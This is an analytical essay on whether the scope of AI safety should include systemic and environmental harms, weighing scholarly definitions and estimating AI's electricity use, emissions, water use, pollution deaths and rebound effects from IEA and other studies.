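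Many researchers and public bodies want AI safety to cover systemic harm, which Fearnley and colleagues define as widespread damage to whole communities, social structures or ecosystems. Their examples include discrimination in court decisions, racial bias in healthcare and the erosion of democratic norms. In 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, included systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

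Fearnley and colleagues oppose this expansion for two reasons. First, safety engineers identify a risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable, but they have no reliable way to do any of this for systemic harms, because those develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. Second, the word "safety" would lose its meaning. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched the concept to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite the journalist Reed Albergotti's comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical injury and isn't responsible for preventing discrimination or layoffs.

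They would add psychological harm instead, meaning emotional or mental suffering or distress. For instance, a chatbot might abuse a user or encourage an eating disorder. Laws on social media already treat such harm as a matter of safety, and psychologists have ways to assess it. Guide 51 may already cover psychological harm, since its current wording no longer limits injury to physical injury.

Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram to show how an assessment might work. An unwanted event, such as a chatbot's abusive reply, goes in the centre. Its causes and the measures that could prevent it go on the left, and its consequences and the measures that could limit them go on the right. The same method would suit an AI system that controls a chemical plant and might release toxic waste into a river, but not climate damage from data centres, because there is no single event to put in the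 centre.

Climate change is a difficult case for their position because it is both physical harm to the environment, which they include, and systemic harm to ecosystems, which they exclude. Their practical objection suggests that they would leave AI's contribution to climate change to other fields, though climate change causes more physical damage than any spill. The engineering argument therefore supports including pollution traceable to a particular system, but it gives much less support for including damage that spreads through the whole climate.

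The boundary could still move as methods improve. Fearnley and colleagues mention that safety engineers worked successfully with outside specialists when they began to assess environmental damage, and they recommend working with mental health professionals in the same way. Climate scientists might help similarly.

Kasirzadeh (2025) also argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that AI safety should learn from older safety fields, but Kasirzadeh's work on cumulative catastrophe covers the slow, interconnected harms that Fearnley and colleagues exclude. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few explicitly addressed extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce some risk.

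According to Kasirzadeh, the engineering approach lets lawmakers regulate failures they can observe without judging predictions about superintelligence. People who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit. This approach would help with environmental harms that show up as clear failures, but not with those that come from normal operation, such as the effects of a data centre's electricity use.

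### A definition that covers every harm from AI

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, proposes a definition of AI safety that does not list specific harms. It counts a research project as AI safety if, and only if, the project aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition therefore covers research on bias, privacy and the energy used to train models, as well as research on terrorism and loss of control.

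Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with this in principle. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people often apply a different definition from the one they profess, and they identify two narrower definitions in use. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field mainly or entirely to catastrophes from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so research counts as AI safety only if it uses engineers' methods.

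Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between these definitions using conceptual engineering. They ask what people need the concept for and which version would serve them best, rather than how people already use the term. They identify two purposes for a concept of AI safety. It should explain what the field's central research projects have in common, and it should help reduce the harm that AI causes.

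They think the Catastrophic Conception fails the first test because much of the field's core research is on existing models and isn't specifically about catastrophe. It also hides connections between small harms and large ones. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such material. The Engineering Conception fails because it leaves out theoretical work, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

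For the second test, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The first funds the projects that would reduce harm most, and governments consult anyone who knows how to reduce it. The other two start by ruling out some projects and experts, so they are likely to miss good ideas. A community devoted to future catastrophes would also favour researchers who already share its outlook, because anyone studying present systems would have to explain how the results apply to future ones. Developers could also exploit a narrow definition by talking about safety while resisting rules on the harms they cause now.

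The argument from hidden connections works less well for the environment than for hate speech. Bias, misinformation and dangerous instructions all come from a model's outputs, so research on one may help with another. Research on a data centre's water use has little in common with research on power-seeking, apart from the aim of preventing harm. By this definition, an engineer who designed a better cooling system to save a river would be doing AI safety research. That would be surprising, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that a good definition may have some surprising results.

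The definition also leaves open what counts as harm. It includes emissions, but it doesn't settle whether the death of fish in a river that nobody uses is a harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety researchers mostly take for granted that an outcome is harmful and study how to prevent it. Someone who wants to include nature for its own sake therefore needs another argument.

### Whether a broad field needs broad safeguards

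Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a research field, and a broad field can have few urgent tasks. Medicine covers both athlete's foot and heart attacks, but an ambulance service can reasonably concentrate on heart attacks. An AI developer could accept that emissions are an AI safety issue and still hold that only the risks of biological weapons and loss of control create a duty to stop development.

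They also respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Under their definition, work on catastrophes would come first only if it did more to reduce harm than other work, and they suspect that it would not always do so. Someone who thought an engineered pandemic was both likely and preventable could accept their definition and still end up with something close to OpenAI's list.

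The definition would still stop developers from dismissing an environmental harm as not a safety issue. They would have to argue instead that the harm was small, that someone else could deal with it better, or that other work was more urgent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, funders to support work that has no link to catastrophe, and governments to consult experts on social harms when discussing AI safety. Consulting more kinds of experts might well lead to a wider range of rules, although the definition doesn't require this.

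Their comparison of the three communities is open to an objection. A community that can choose from all projects will do at least as well as one that can choose from only some, if it judges them accurately. Real funders have to compare a small chance of extinction with the near certainty of a much smaller harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't explain how to do this. A funder might overrate harms that are easy to see, since nobody gets feedback on preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Setting aside part of a budget for catastrophic risks could correct that error, even though some projects would then not compete on their merits.

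A narrow definition of AI safety need not cause more harm overall if specialists in AI ethics and environmental science deal with the harms it leaves out. Fearnley and colleagues prefer an arrangement like this. They regard safe AI as one part of ethical AI, which also covers social, cultural, political and economic harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably answer that the excluded specialists lose influence when politicians ask for advice on "AI safety". That depends on whom governments invite to advise, and they could invite both groups, whatever the groups call themselves.

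### Planet-centred AI

The ecological argument applies even to AI systems that do what people want. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, proposes "planet-centered AI", in which developers treat the health and limits of ecosystems as design requirements from the start. This approach aims to protect the planet as a whole, including people.

Pérez-Ortiz argues that common AI methods suit what planners call tame problems, which have a stable goal and a clear measure of success. One example is turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most electricity. Conserving wildlife and reducing poverty are wicked problems, a term from the 1970s for problems whose goals are disputed and which change when people try to solve them. The effects of a solution may take decades to appear and may be impossible to undo.

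In farming, an AI system that works as intended can make such a problem worse. Drones that use AI to spray more precisely can reduce the amount of pesticide used on a field. But few small farmers have access to the technology, so it can help large farms take over more land and plant single crops over wide areas. That type of farming tends to depend on heavy pesticide use.

Self-driving electric cars may have a similar effect, because people travel more when travel is easier. Pérez-Ortiz cites an estimate that they could cause about 8% more greenhouse gas emissions over their life cycle than electric cars with human drivers, despite using energy more efficiently on the road.

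Some people argue that a planetary approach would add nothing because AI safety already covers long-term and catastrophic risks, but Pérez-Ortiz says that AI safety research, while essential, deals with a different class of risk. It focuses on whether systems pursue the intended goals and stay under control. The planetary question is whether those goals are compatible with a stable environment when millions of people pursue them with AI's help. Making the drones follow instructions more reliably would not have changed what happened to the small farms.

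This answer fits company safety frameworks better than it fits AI safety research as a whole. Critch and Russell's automated economy and Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment also involve systems that do what their owners ask. Pérez-Ortiz adds a concern with ecological damage in its own right, and practical requirements for people who build AI for uses such as farming. These developers would have to map the wider system first, explain how the AI's outputs should lead to a good result, and compare the AI with a solution that doesn't use it. After release, they would have to watch for side effects and have a plan to withdraw the system if necessary.

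These requirements increase with the difficulty of the problem, so the wind farm would need only normal testing. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer can't map every system its customers might affect. The companies and public agencies that put such a model to a particular use would have to do most of the work.

### A claim that researchers could test

Pérez-Ortiz makes the argument testable by predicting that AI systems are "more likely to exacerbate systemic instability than to mitigate it" when people optimise them for efficiency or another narrow goal, in areas full of wicked problems, without considering feedback and long-term effects. Evidence that planet-centred systems reduce rebound effects, or give an ecosystem more room to recover from shocks, would support the approach, while evidence that they do neither would count against it.

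Few arguments about indirect harm come with a test, so it is an advantage that this one does. But the proposed test doesn't quite match the prediction. Finding that planet-centred farming software did less damage than ordinary software would show that the new approach was better, but ordinary software might still do more good than harm. To test the prediction, researchers would need to examine a fair sample of ordinary systems, not just well-known failures, and find out whether most of them made things worse.

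Wicked problems also make the test difficult. Pérez-Ortiz lists ten of their properties, taken from the planning theorists Rittel and Webber. One is that no immediate or final test can show whether a solution worked, because its consequences continue to unfold. Another is that every attempt has lasting effects, which rules out ordinary trial and error. Researchers could more easily test narrower versions of the claim, such as whether a particular kind of routing software increases total traffic.

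### How often AI ethics guidelines mention nature

Pérez-Ortiz reports that only 16 to 26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly mention ecosystems, sustainability or living things other than people, and cites this as evidence of neglect. The 26% figure comes from *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed 146 documents published between 2011 and 2021 by governments, companies, research groups and others. All 146 expressed concern for people, and about 38 expressed some concern for anything non-human.

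Rigley and colleagues counted any document that mentioned non-human life or the environment anywhere in its text. One qualified because it discussed how natural landscapes might affect self-driving cars. The number is lower if only core principles count. About seven in ten of the documents had a set of core principles, and only 20% of those sets included non-human life or the environment.

The lower figure probably comes from an older survey that Rigley and colleagues used as a starting point, in which 14 of 84 guidelines mentioned sustainability. Pérez-Ortiz also cites a third work, but judging by its title, it is about AI risks in online media, not ethics guidelines. The range therefore fairly summarizes two overlapping surveys of older documents, but it does not measure current practice. Neither survey covers the company safety frameworks that began to appear in 2023.

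Critics sometimes overstate the neglect of animals. *Animals the forgotten stakeholders in AI ethics discourses* describes recent frameworks, guidelines and laws as focusing exclusively on benefits and risks for people. Most of the documents in the 2023 review fit that description, but a substantial minority did not, and the EU's later Code of Practice mentions non-human welfare.

A label such as "human-centred" is also weak evidence that someone disregards nature. Designers often use it to mean that a system should serve people before profit or technical performance. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that documents with the label were less likely than others to include non-human life, and none had a core principle devoted to it alone.

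### Protecting nature for people's sake or for its own

People can want to protect a forest because it stores carbon, provides medicine and prevents floods. They can also think destroying it would be wrong even if nobody lost anything. Philosophers call the first kind of value instrumental and the second intrinsic. Rigley and colleagues describe a range of views about what has intrinsic value. The table applies these views to two invented cases.

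| View | What matters for its own sake | All the fish die in a river nobody uses | An AI-run poultry farm produces more meat but makes the birds suffer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong anthropocentrism | People only | No harm, unless it affects people in some other way | A harm only if people are worse off |
| Moderate anthropocentrism | People most, other things less | A harm, but human interests come first | A harm that benefits to people could outweigh |
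| Sentiocentrism | Every animal that can suffer | A harm if fish can suffer | A serious harm |
| Biocentrism | Every living thing | A harm | A harm |
| Ecocentrism | Whole communities of living things and their relationships | A serious harm, even if the fish felt nothing | Depends mainly on the farm's effect on its surroundings |

Adding "the environment" to a definition of harm would not satisfy everyone who wants safeguards to cover more than people. Someone concerned with suffering would want the poultry farm included even if it did no unusual damage to an ecosystem. Protecting ecosystems can also conflict with preventing suffering. If an AI system guided hunters who were removing an invasive species from an island, an ecocentrist might welcome it for saving the native plants, while a sentiocentrist would count the suffering of the hunted animals as a harm.

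Even the strongest human-centred view supports a good deal of environmental protection. Kant thought that people have duties concerning nature because others may have a use for it, and because needless destruction damages the character of the person who does it. People's dependence on a stable climate is reason enough to act on climate change. The disagreement over whether animals and nature matter in their own right is most important for farm animals, remote ecosystems and species with no known use.

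Pérez-Ortiz argues that human-centred approaches are too slow even when people depend on nature, because they treat environmental damage only as a sign of later harm to people. Ecosystems may decline long before anyone falls ill. This is a good reason to monitor them directly, even for those who don't think nature has intrinsic value. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer without waiting to count the extra cases of skin cancer. A safeguard meant only to protect people could work the same way, by setting a limit on pollution and taking effect when someone exceeds it.

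The case for nature's intrinsic value has to rest on moral arguments. Many people already accept part of it, since they think cruelty to a stray dog is wrong whether or not it upsets anyone. People agree much less about plants or rivers, and a rule for AI developers would be a strange place to settle the question for everyone.

### Measuring nature against people

There is no agreed unit for measuring the harms a broader definition would add. Deaths and dollars are imperfect measures, but a company can use them to compare a cyberattack with a chemical weapon. Nobody has an accepted way to decide how many dead fish are as bad as one human injury, or whether losing a rare beetle is worse than losing a common one. A price on nature reflects only what people would pay for it, not any value it has for its own sake.

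Pérez-Ortiz accepts that every measure leaves something out, and proposes keeping the effects separate. An evaluation could show, for example, that one version of a farming system produces more food and another does less damage to wildlife, so that people can debate the choice openly. This helps with choosing between designs, but less with deciding whether to stop, because someone still has to say how much damage is too much. To decide this, environmental regulators set a fixed limit for each pollutant, and AI safeguards could use similar limits without converting everything into one unit. The limits would still reflect a judgement about what society will tolerate, as they do in Guide 51.

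Protecting nature can also hurt people. Conservation groups use cameras and AI to monitor wildlife and plan patrols against poachers. Pérez-Ortiz notes that the cameras also record Indigenous people and other residents, and that such monitoring is linked to militarised conservation and to treating subsistence hunting as a crime. A system could score well on protecting animals while making life worse for some of the poorest people nearby.

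In other cases, causing environmental harm could greatly benefit people. If a model helped scientists eliminate a species of mosquito that spreads malaria, a broad definition would count the extinction as a harm. A filter that blocked every request involving extinction would prevent this research, which might save many children. Supporters of a broad definition can reply that safeguards can count something as a harm without always forbidding it. Under moderate anthropocentrism, the scientists would need a good reason to eliminate the species, and preventing malaria would be one.

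That reply works only where a framework allows people to weigh one harm against another. Rigley and colleagues quote the European Commission's expert group on AI, which described principles such as human dignity as "absolute" and not open to balancing. Developers could give human life the same absolute protection and still count environmental damage whenever preventing it doesn't conflict with protecting life.

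The remaining worry is that if a framework treated a polluted river and an engineered pandemic as the same kind of emergency, staff might work on the river when they were needed for the pandemic. Engineers avoid this problem by matching the response to the risk. An AI developer could do the same by setting annual limits for pollution and a duty to halt development of a model that could help cause a pandemic. The two rules could be in separate documents, with different people responsible for each.

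## How much environmental harm AI causes, and whether it could be catastrophic

AI uses roughly 0.5% of the world's electricity and probably causes less than 0.2% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Both shares are rising fast, and they cover only computing, the first of the three levels into which Carmeno and colleagues sort AI's impacts. At the second level, particular uses of AI could prevent several times more emissions than the computing causes, though other uses increase emissions. Researchers know least about the third level, slow change in how people live and what economies produce, which is also where a catastrophe is most plausible.

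### How much electricity AI uses

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (April 2026), all the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of the world's total electricity use, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh.

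Most of that went on other computing, such as streaming video, storing files and running company software. The IEA separately counts "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to reach about 465 TWh in 2030. Kauf (2026), a presentation for the IEA also called *Key questions on energy and AI*, shows AI-focused use tripling between 2025 and 2030 while conventional use grows by 40%. These figures put AI-focused centres' use in 2025 at around 140 TWh, a little under 30% of the data-centre total. This is only a rough guide to AI's use, because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

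Even the figure for 2025 is an estimate and not a meter reading. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, then works out the average power of each one:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

A server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full power, and runs at half its capacity, would average 6 kilowatts. The IEA then multiplies the total for all equipment by a factor that covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. In 2025 the equipment used 352 TWh and the average factor was 1.38, for a total of about 485 TWh. This figure can be partly checked against company reports. Four of the largest operators used 110 TWh in 2024, but the IEA had to infer Amazon's share from the company's water use.

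The projections depend on how many people adopt AI and how quickly suppliers can build the equipment. The IEA has four cases.

| Case | Main assumption | TWh in 2030 | TWh in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 | 942 |
| High Efficiency | Normal demand, but leaner models and better hardware | 868 | 1,013 |
| Base | Strong growth, held back by supply bottlenecks | 945 | 1,193 |
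| Lift-Off | Stronger adoption, with the bottlenecks gradually resolved | 1,008 | 1,637 |

The cases for 2030 are close together because physical shortages limit all of them. A new gas turbine can take around five years to arrive, and in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Analysts think makers of high-bandwidth memory can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. These limits should ease after 2030, and the IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

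AI's energy use has kept growing even though the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But people also use AI for much heavier work. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized model's chips use about 0.05 watt-hours to generate a short text, while a task for an AI agent that reasons through several steps takes about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much. Agents can also keep running when nobody is waiting for an answer. Cheaper computing makes such uses affordable, which is a rebound effect.

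### Emissions and water

According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, generating electricity for data centres, for all computing including AI, released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5% of the 35 billion tonnes from burning fuel worldwide. If the electricity for AI-focused centres is about as carbon-intensive as that for other data centres, AI's share in 2025 was about 60 million tonnes.

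In its latest projection, the IEA expects data-centre emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of emissions from electricity generation. An earlier IEA presentation (2025) put the figure at up to 500 million tonnes, or 1.5% of all energy emissions. The agency still expects data centres to be one of the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions grow this decade. A country trying to cut its total emissions may therefore have to cut more in other sectors.

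These figures leave out emissions from backup generators, chip manufacturing and building construction. Data-centre companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of the sector's consumption. These contracts help to finance wind and solar farms, but they don't guarantee that the servers run on clean power at every hour. Some operators are also installing their own gas-fired power, which the IEA expects to reach 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. As demand grew, Google's emissions rose 51% between 2019 and 2024 despite its efficiency gains and renewable contracts, according to figures that Schön and colleagues collected.

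Researchers have studied water much less. Fewer than 5% of the environmental studies that Carmeno and colleagues reviewed considered it. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used to generate their electricity, and that this could roughly double by 2030. The current figure is just over half a cubic kilometre, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year for all purposes. But the global total is a poor guide to the harm, because a data centre that uses evaporation for cooling may matter a great deal in a dry town and not at all in a rainy one.

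### Deaths from air pollution

Power stations and diesel generators that supply data centres emit carbon dioxide, which does its damage over decades, and fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm people living downwind much sooner. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of data centres on health in the United States, counting pollution from backup generators, the power stations that supply data centres, and the factories that make the chips. It used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency that estimates how pollution spreads between counties, how many illnesses and deaths follow, and what these cost in dollars.

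Han and colleagues estimated that in 2030 there could be up to about 1,300 premature deaths, 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and more than $20 billion in costs. Deaths make up most of the cost, because US agencies value preventing each one at more than $10 million.

These are projections from a model, not counts of actual victims. They depend on how fast data centres grow and how clean the grid becomes. They also cover all computing, although by the IEA's figures AI-focused centres account for about 70% of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030. An operator could object that the method attributes the regional grid's pollution to it and makes little allowance for the clean power it has bought elsewhere. That objection is stronger for carbon dioxide than for particles, because a solar farm in Texas doesn't reduce particle pollution around a gas plant in Virginia.

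The harm could depend on where data centres are built. Kauf counts 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States, and all but two of them lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more residents. Where these sites burn gas for their own power, more people may breathe the exhaust than if the same electricity came from a remote plant.

If the estimate is even roughly right, this is the clearest case of AI hardware killing people through the environment. The harm is serious, but ordinary measures such as filters, cleaner generators and stricter permits would prevent much of it. It also doesn't grow by itself, as a pandemic does.

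### What AI saves, and what it helps to burn

AI can also reduce emissions. The IEA lists software that spots methane leaks in satellite images, chooses better routes for vehicles (saving 5 to 10% of their energy) and controls heating and cooling in buildings (saving around 10%). The agency estimates that if industries widely adopted existing AI applications, they could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, four times the data-centre emissions in its Base Case.

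Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated larger savings in *Green and intelligent*. They found that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of added emissions from data centres. Their estimate is higher partly because they assume that AI would speed up the spread of low-carbon products such as alternatives to meat. The savings therefore depend on what people choose to eat and drive as well as on what AI can do.

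Both estimates describe potential savings. The IEA says there is currently "no momentum" that could ensure widespread adoption, so the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Companies may lack the necessary data, sensors or skilled staff. Even the full saving would be "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change", according to the IEA, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

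The but-for test should apply to the savings credited to AI as well as to the harms. If a building manager would otherwise have installed an ordinary thermostat with a timer, AI deserves credit only for the improvement over the timer. People who ask for proof that AI caused an environmental harm can't consistently credit AI with every tonne saved by a system that contains some AI.

Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract fuel. Burning a barrel of oil releases a little over 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI helped companies produce an extra million barrels a day, about 1% of normal world consumption, burning that oil would release about 160 million tonnes a year. The net increase would be smaller, because cheaper oil from one field pushes some other producers out of the market. But even if half of the new oil replaced other oil, burning the rest would still release more carbon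 dioxide than all of today's AI-focused data centres.

| Source or saving | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|
| All fuel burning, 2024 | 35,000 |
| All data centres, 2024 | 180 |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 (rough estimate) | 60 |
| An extra million barrels of oil a day, before any offset | 160 |
| All data centres, 2035 (IEA Base Case) | 350 |
| Savings from existing AI applications if widely adopted, 2035 (IEA) | 1,400 |

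Nobody has a reliable figure for AI's net environmental effect. The IEA warns against simply adding its estimates together, because it based the data centre estimate on detailed tracking of equipment but extrapolated the savings estimate from case studies.

Carmeno and colleagues found that 82% of 523 environmental studies presented AI's effects as mostly positive and only 8% as mostly negative. But researchers often study systems built to help the environment, such as smart electricity grids, and ignore the supply chain and later changes in behaviour. Of the studies of particular applications, 92% were positive, compared with 53% of the few that looked at systemic effects. We can't use these counts to judge whether AI helps or harms the environment overall, because they reflect what researchers have chosen to study.

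### A framework for systemic change

Schön and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the German Informatics Society to map this less-studied level. Their framework traces harm from the conditions in which companies develop AI, through the mechanisms that spread it, to its observable impacts. The table lists what they put at each stage and shows how self-driving cars might fit.

| Stage | What the framework includes | How self-driving cars might fit |
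|---|---|---|
| Structural conditions | Concentrated power, limited governance, market pressure, technical opacity | A few companies run the fleets, earn more from more trips and publish little data |
| Amplification mechanisms | Rebound effects, path dependencies, integration into infrastructure, competing objectives, biased algorithms, effects on public information, excessive faith in technical fixes | Easier travel leads to longer trips, and cities cut bus services and build for cars |
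| Impacts | Depletion and toxicity, loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, weaker social and ecological resilience | More energy use and road building, and fewer alternatives if the system fails |

The stages can reinforce one another. A city that has closed its bus routes has less power to bargain with the company that replaced them, which strengthens the conditions that led to the harm. This is path dependency, in the sense that an early choice makes later alternatives more expensive, even when people regret it.

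The framework is useful for finding questions to ask about a particular system, but it offers much weaker evidence about how often the harms occur. Schön and colleagues carried out a narrative review, meaning they explored the literature without a fixed protocol. One author selected the sources, which were nearly all in English, and some had not been peer reviewed. The six interviews, two for each of the case studies on farming, oil and gas, and waste, were meant to illustrate the framework, not test it. The researchers acknowledge these limits and say their focus on risk may make the report seem pessimistic about technology. They still want systemic assessments to be a condition for releasing models. That recommendation is precautionary, since the report doesn't measure the size of the risks.

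### Working through a rebound effect

Rebound effects are easier to quantify than most mechanisms in the framework. Pérez-Ortiz cites two studies of self-driving cars. Onat and colleagues (2023) found that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, through smoother and more efficient driving. Taiebat and colleagues (2019) estimated that households would travel between 2% and 47% more, because travel time is less of a burden when people can work or sleep on the way.

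If emissions per kilometre fall by 21% and only the distance travelled also changes, total emissions are 0.79 times the old level, multiplied by the ratio of new distance to old.

| Increase in travel | Change in total emissions | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% lower | About 8% |
| 27% | No change | 100% |
| 47% | 16% higher | About 177% |

The break-even point of about 27% lies well inside the estimated range, so we can't determine from these two studies whether self-driving cars would raise or lower emissions from driving. The calculation also combines figures for different cars and different households as if they were the same.

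The 8% rise in life-cycle emissions that Pérez-Ortiz cites for self-driving electric cars also comes from Onat and colleagues. It includes manufacturing and infrastructure as well as extra travel. Savings on the road matter less for an electric car, because a larger share of its emissions comes from building it.

People also benefit from the extra travel. The rebound effect includes trips by elderly people who can visit friends again, and few would call those trips harmful in themselves. A carbon price or a road charge would reduce the emissions without anyone having to decide which journeys are worthwhile. If electricity were clean and factories efficient, the extra travel would affect the climate far less, though it would still need roads and land.

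### A small share of a very large danger

The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a Carbon Brief article about the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*. That much warming could kill a great many people. Could AI's emissions be catastrophic because they add to it?

Data centres would add little to global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C. The IEA's high figure for data centre emissions in 2035 is 500 million tonnes. If data centres released that much every year until 2100, the total would be about 37 billion tonnes, which would add less than 0.02°C. AI would be responsible for only part of that. The IEA's main scenarios already allow for the growth of data centres, so the 2.4°C already includes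 most of this warming.

Some parts of the climate may have tipping points, such as a temperature beyond which an ice sheet can no longer recover. Near one, a small amount of extra warming could have a huge effect, which is a strong reason to cut emissions quickly. But nobody knows exactly where these points are, and a tonne of emissions from a data centre is no more likely to trigger one than a tonne from a cement works. The chance that AI's hundredths of a degree make the difference is roughly proportional to their share of the warming still to come.

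A small share of an enormous harm can still be large. If climate change killed ten million people this century, a sector responsible for 0.5% of it would account for 50,000 deaths. That is more deaths than any company's or legislature's severity threshold requires. Defenders of the narrow position therefore can't rely on the claim that AI's emissions harm too few people. They have to argue instead that the emissions are an ordinary part of a general problem, and that the policies that work for other sources also work for AI.

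This argument is convincing at today's scale. Where a government caps total emissions from electricity, as the European Union does, a new data centre mainly raises the price of permits, and other polluters have to cut more. Without a cap, the data centre adds to total emissions, and a developer can reduce that increase by choosing a different site or supplier.

### What very fast growth would change

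For AI to cause an environmental collapse that would not otherwise have happened, it would have to change the size or direction of the whole economy. The production web is one scenario in which it does. AI's current footprint is little guide to how likely such a collapse is, because a percentage from 2025 can become irrelevant within a few doublings.

AI-focused data centres used about 140 TWh of electricity in 2025. If that kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, they would use as much electricity in around 13 years as the whole world does now. With today's mix of power stations, that electricity alone would release some 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a third of the current total from burning fuel. The IEA expects much slower growth of around 27% a year to 2030. Shortages of turbines, memory and grid connections are good reasons to agree with that forecast, but weaker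 reasons to be confident that growth will stay slower until 2040.

AI could also raise energy use outside data centres by making the economy grow faster. The IEA modelled this using OECD work in which AI lifts world GDP in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8% above its expected level. Energy demand then rises by 0.9 to 2.6%. Even the upper figure, which is comparable to Japan's annual demand, is modest compared with the effects of energy policy and technology. Demand rises less than GDP because most of the growth in this scenario comes from services in rich countries, such as finance and software, that need relatively little energy.

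The IEA mentions a much more extreme scenario by Korinek and Suh (2024), in which AI able to match people at most work leads to economic growth of 18% a year, but does not model its effect on energy. At that rate the economy would be five times larger after a decade. Since 2000, energy demand has grown by 1.9% a year while GDP has grown by 3.3%. If the ratio between these growth rates stayed the same, energy demand would grow by about 10% a year and reach 2.7 times its present level after ten years. With an unchanged mix of fuels, carbon dioxide alone would then warm the world by about a degree every 25 years.

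Each step is open to doubt. Companies could hardly open enough coal mines and gas fields to triple production in ten years. Solar panels and batteries are easier to make in huge numbers, and an economy with very capable AI might make them cheaply. The relationship between growth and energy use could also weaken if most of the new output were software or medical research. But growth of 18% a year would probably need robots, factories and mines as well, which could use more energy than the relationship implies.

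Even clean energy could warm the planet if its use grew enough, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat now amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible beside the effect of greenhouse gases. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 4 watts per square metre. Energy use would have to grow a hundredfold to match that, which would take less than 50 years at 10% a year. Nuclear or fusion power would add this heat without releasing any carbon. Solar panels would add much less, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would need a lot of land.

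Growth of this kind is a speculative route to catastrophe, and people would have time to notice it. Energy use, mining and land clearance would rise far beyond anything in the IEA's cases years before the damage became irreversible. Whether people could then slow the growth would depend on who controlled the companies and machines behind it, and an emissions limit would work only as well as the government could enforce it. An early warning system would need to track how much mining, construction and manufacturing AI systems carry out, and how fast that activity is growing, as well as the power consumption of data centres.

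## Whether indirect harm can be attributed, measured and given a threshold

A warning of environmental or economic damage helps a developer only if the developer can tell how much of the damage its own models cause and how much damage should make it stop. Critics of a broad scope argue that nobody can tell either. They are mostly right about harms that spread through an economy or a political system. Their argument is weaker for pollution, because researchers can now trace some of it to a single data centre. The rules that exclude pollution do so mainly for other reasons.

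### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test suits harms that would not have happened without one particular act. For example, if a model gives a novice the missing step in making a nerve agent, and no other source would have provided it, the victims would have lived without the model's help.

The test fails when there are more causes than the harm needs. Suppose two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Neither fire passes the test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Similarly, if a thousand firms each replace a few workers with AI and a town's economy collapses, no firm passes the test if the economy would have collapsed without that firm's cuts. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that withdrew its model could expect customers to switch to a rival's, and could truthfully say that its own decision made no difference.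 Kasirzadeh's criticism of Anthropic's 2023 definition was partly about this gap.

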